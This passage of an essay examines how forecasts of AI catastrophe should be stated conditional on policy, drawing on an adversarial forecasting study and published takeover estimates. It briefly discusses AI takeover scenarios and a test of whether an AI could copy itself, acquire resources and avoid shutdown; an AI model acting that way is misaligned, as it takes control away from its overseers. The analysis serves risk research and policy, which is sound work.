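| Risk if governments impose limits | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| Risk if they never do | 13.4% | 9.7% |
| Reduction from imposing limits | 6.7 points | none |

Suppose limits are worth their cost only if they cut the risk by at least two percentage points. Anna should then advise the minister to impose them, and Ben should advise spending the money on something else. A survey of only their overall probabilities would show complete agreement. If the minister trusts them equally, she should expect limits to cut the risk by about 3.4 points, so she should impose them.

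People can also disagree about the overall risk and give the same advice. Someone who puts the risk at 1% with limits and 4% without them is much less worried than Ben, but she should side with Anna.

A forecaster can avoid this confusion by reporting four things.

- The overall probability. This is the right figure for people who can't influence the outcome, such as an insurer.
- The probability under each named policy. These should be effect forecasts, and she should say what the policy requires, when it starts and how well she expects people to obey it.
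- The difference between those probabilities, which is what a decision could change.
- Who would have to decide, and what each of them could achieve alone.

The last item is easy to forget. Anna's 6.7-point reduction assumes that all the governments that matter impose limits. If the United States could cut the risk by only one point on its own, an American president who saw just the larger figure would overestimate her power and might put too little effort into persuading China.

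### Why the minister shouldn't predict her own choice

The overall risk of 9.7% is the wrong figure for a minister who controls the decision. On Anna's figures, she can choose between a risk of 6.7% and one of 13.4%. Even if she thinks, from her past behaviour, that she is 25% likely to impose limits, averaging the two risks on that basis would treat her choice as something she can't control.

The minister also shouldn't treat her choice as evidence of how dangerous AI is. An outsider who sees her impose limits may reasonably conclude that AI looks dangerous, but she has already read the reports that worry her, so she learns nothing more about AI from her own decision. If she refused limits because catastrophes are rarer in worlds without them, she would be acting as if her refusal could make AI easier to control.

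The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people can't coherently assign probabilities to their options while choosing between them. Others, including Alan Hájek, disagree. The minister doesn't need to settle this, because she can't learn which option is better from even an accurate prediction of what she will do.

She should still predict what she and her successors will do later, and how other governments will respond. If she plans to impose limits after the next serious accident but suspects that she will then find a reason to wait, her plan is worth less than it seems.

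*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends that governments adopt Plan A and predicts what would follow if they did. It also estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt the plan. The project can reasonably make this estimate because it isn't the one deciding. A president could not reasonably use the estimate as a reason to reject the plan, because it is a forecast of her own behaviour.

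### Worried and sceptical forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups can't show how common either view is.

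The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Participants argued online and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI, which Carlsmith's definition could include.

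| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited a change in how they expected governments and the public to respond, since GPT-4 had just come out and politicians were starting to pay attention. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which had hardly figured in the original estimate.

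Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Such projects also often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports responses from scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

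The participants and organizers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, most of them answerable by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

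That reduction is small, but there is a mathematical reason to expect this. On average, learning the answer to a question can narrow the gap between two forecasters only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1% agree that the answer has a 50% chance of being "yes". After a "yes", they would move to 30% and 0.2%, and after a "no", to 10% and 0%. The gap would be 29.8 points or 10 points, which averages 19.9, the same as it is now.

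Now suppose the worried forecaster gives the finding an 80% chance and would move to 24% if it came true and 4% if it didn't, while the sceptic gives it a 20% chance and would move to 0.5% or 0%. An observer who puts the chance at 50% would expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink to about 14 points. But in the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments and still disagreed about extinction. If the same was true of these two groups, no question about 2030 could narrow the gap between them much.

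The two groups differed much more about the long term. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants). But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

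They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. That may explain why the worried group used theoretical arguments, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

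All these estimates are more than three years old. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, but we can infer little from this about whether AI will kill everyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a panel of experts called LEAP. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the state of AI most resembles a "rapid progress" scenario. An expert could give that answer by being certain that 23% of the panel will say so, or by seeing a 23% chance that everyone will, so the figure isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The question is also about the speed of progress, so the answers can't replace the 2023 estimates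 of catastrophe.

### Is the disagreement about machines or people?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written disagreement about catastrophe concerned four things: how soon AI will be powerful enough to cause one, how often it will have goals that lead it to kill people, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Three of these are mostly about technology, but counting topics doesn't show how much each contributes to the disagreement.

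The size of the gap is a better guide. The worried group's final median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a difference of a factor of about 167. If society's response explained all of it, the sceptics would have to believe that people will prevent at least 166 of every 167 catastrophes that the worried group expects. Some sceptics did expect a strong response, because governments will pay more attention as AI becomes more powerful. But one sceptic, called Blake in the study, put the risk at about one in a thousand while suspecting that safeguards would be only "haphazard and partially effective". A worried participant told Blake that these beliefs didn't seem compatible. Blake's low estimate rested partly on the many complications that might prevent extinction.

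The participants' views on regulation support the same conclusion. All 11 worried participants said they would be less worried if the AI regulation described in one of the questions came into force. Six sceptics agreed, but the other five said it would make no difference to their estimates. The prospect of regulation therefore can't explain why those five, at least, put the risk so low. However, participants were forecasting the risk if the regulation came into force, not how much the regulation itself would change the risk.

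Technology therefore seems to account for more of the gap than society's response does, although nobody can separate the two completely. How soon AI far surpasses people depends partly on how hard companies pursue it, and how hard it is to kill everyone depends partly on how well people defend themselves. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides premises more finely into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. On that scheme, Anna and Ben disagree about a causal premise, while a dispute about whether permanent rule by AI counts as a catastrophe is partly definitional.

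A future study could test this by asking both groups to estimate the risk under the same imposed policies, such as a ten-year halt and a race with no regulation. If the sceptics' estimate stayed near 0.1% even for the race, their optimism would have little to do with governments, whereas a rise to 10% would mean that it depended on governments a great deal.

### Estimates that name a policy

People who work on AI often publish a "p(doom)", their personal probability of disaster. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects these figures and cautions that they aren't strictly comparable, because they use different definitions of doom, time periods and conditions. The 2023 study had this problem too, since its main question didn't specify what governments would do. A few recent estimates are more useful because they specify what governments would do.

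In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under several plans that need different amounts of political will. Greenblatt put the risk at 7% under the most ambitious plan and 75% under "Plan E", in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo gave his figures in the July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize. According to another summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his higher figure assumes the current race continues.

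| Forecaster | Outcome | Assumed policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | His Plan A | 7% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Almost no dedicated effort | 75% |
| Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe | Plan A in *AI 2040* | About 15% |
| Kokotajlo | People lose control of AI | The current race | More than 50% |

These are the judgements of two colleagues, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between strangers. The gap between Greenblatt's figures also may not be the effect of choosing a better plan. As with limits, the worlds that adopt an ambitious plan could be unusually dangerous to begin with, or they might have unusually competent governments and so face lower risks anyway.

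Kokotajlo's figures illustrate why it matters who is deciding. Suppose, to simplify, that the risk of the same catastrophe is 15% with the deal and 50% without it. The two governments could cut the risk by 35 percentage points by signing. A campaign group that raised the chance of a deal from 5% to 20% would cut the overall risk from about 48% to 43%. That would be a remarkable achievement for a campaign group, but it is about a seventh of the reduction the governments could make.

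Naming the policy a forecast assumes also makes it easier to see when events have made that assumption out of date. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it didn't expect whichever company won the race to slow down on its own to reduce existential risk. Anthropic's later six-week delay counts slightly against this, but Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year, so the delay should lower his estimate only a little.

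### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the behaviour it tries to predict. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study pointed to a "warning paradox", in which people who worry more about AI are more likely to take serious precautions. But a warning that superintelligence is near also signals to investors and generals that it is possible. *AI 2027* had millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance. Readers might conclude from it either that America needs a treaty or that it needs to build superintelligence first.

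Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if nobody is worried, and each percentage point in a famous forecaster's estimate prompts enough caution to reduce the risk by half a point. Publishing 20% would lower the risk to 10%, and publishing 10% would lower it to 15%, so neither forecast would be accurate. Only an estimate of about 13.3% would still be accurate after people reacted to it, because 20 − 13.3/2 ≈ 13.3. Publishing 20% would reduce the risk further, which gives her a reason to exaggerate, but if people noticed, they might ignore her next warning.

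In a race, a forecast can instead raise the risk by making rivals hurry. Suppose the risk is 10% if a forecaster publishes nothing, and each percentage point she publishes adds half a point. If she publishes 20%, the risk rises to 20%, so her forecast is accurate even though it doubled the risk. She can avoid some of this trouble by publishing a separate estimate for each possible response, since "20% if nobody takes precautions" can stay true when people do take them.

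Historians could look for evidence that a warning led to prevention, encouraged a race, or both. If it led to prevention, people should have adopted measures against the danger it described after it appeared, and cited it as a reason. Near misses should also have become rarer where people took those measures than where they didn't. If it encouraged a race, budgets should have risen, safety tests should have become shorter, and executives or officials should have cited the warning to justify the hurry. OpenAI's stoppages in 2026 followed accidents involving its own agents, so they are better evidence that accidents make companies careful than that warnings do.

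Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, is a well-documented example of this. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its plans. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

A warning is harder to judge when the disaster doesn't happen. Blake cited the Y2K bug, which many people feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000, as an example of alarming theories with little bearing on reality. Little went wrong that day, but governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on preparations, and programmers had fixed many real faults. Countries that spent much less also had few serious problems, which is better evidence that the fears were exaggerated. Even this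 isn't conclusive, because those countries benefited from repairs others had made to shared software.

The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be only weak evidence for the sceptics over the worried group in the 2023 study. The worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, so the probability of no catastrophe is 80% if the worried group is right and 99.88% if the sceptics are. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible should raise her confidence in the sceptics from 50% to only about 56% if no catastrophe occurs. If the warning itself had halved the risk to 10%, her confidence should rise to about 53%.

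Making a forecast depend on people's choices could become an excuse for never admitting that a warning was wrong. The group worried about AI risk can avoid that by saying what should happen earlier if they are right. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the group would be less worried if, by 2030, nobody had found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. This test comes much earlier, but it can reveal more about the technology than about how well people would respond.

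### Fatalism and false comfort

People can change the level of risk from AI. Kokotajlo's overall view is that researchers won't make superintelligence safe in time, partly because he predicts that people such as government ministers won't act. He thinks the risk would be far lower if they did. A minister who hears only his overall view might wrongly decide that limits on AI are pointless.

The opposite mistake is to treat the risk as small because somebody could reduce it. On Anna's figures, limits would reduce the risk to 6.7%, but governments adopt them in only a quarter of worlds, so the overall risk is still 9.7%. People who rely on the warning paradox can make this mistake together. If every government expects the others to be frightened into acting, none may act. Worry also doesn't reliably lead to laws, as Congress's inaction in late 2026 showed.

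Whether fatalism or false comfort does more harm depends on who holds it. Fatalism is worse in a president who could sign a deal, because she gives up the whole reduction in risk that the deal would bring. False comfort is worse in people who can only prepare for what others decide. The health minister of a small country, for example, may neglect emergency planning because she expects Washington and Beijing to cooperate. False comfort is also dangerous in a president who expects her successor to act. She should ask why her successor would be more willing to act than she is, and whether there will still be time.
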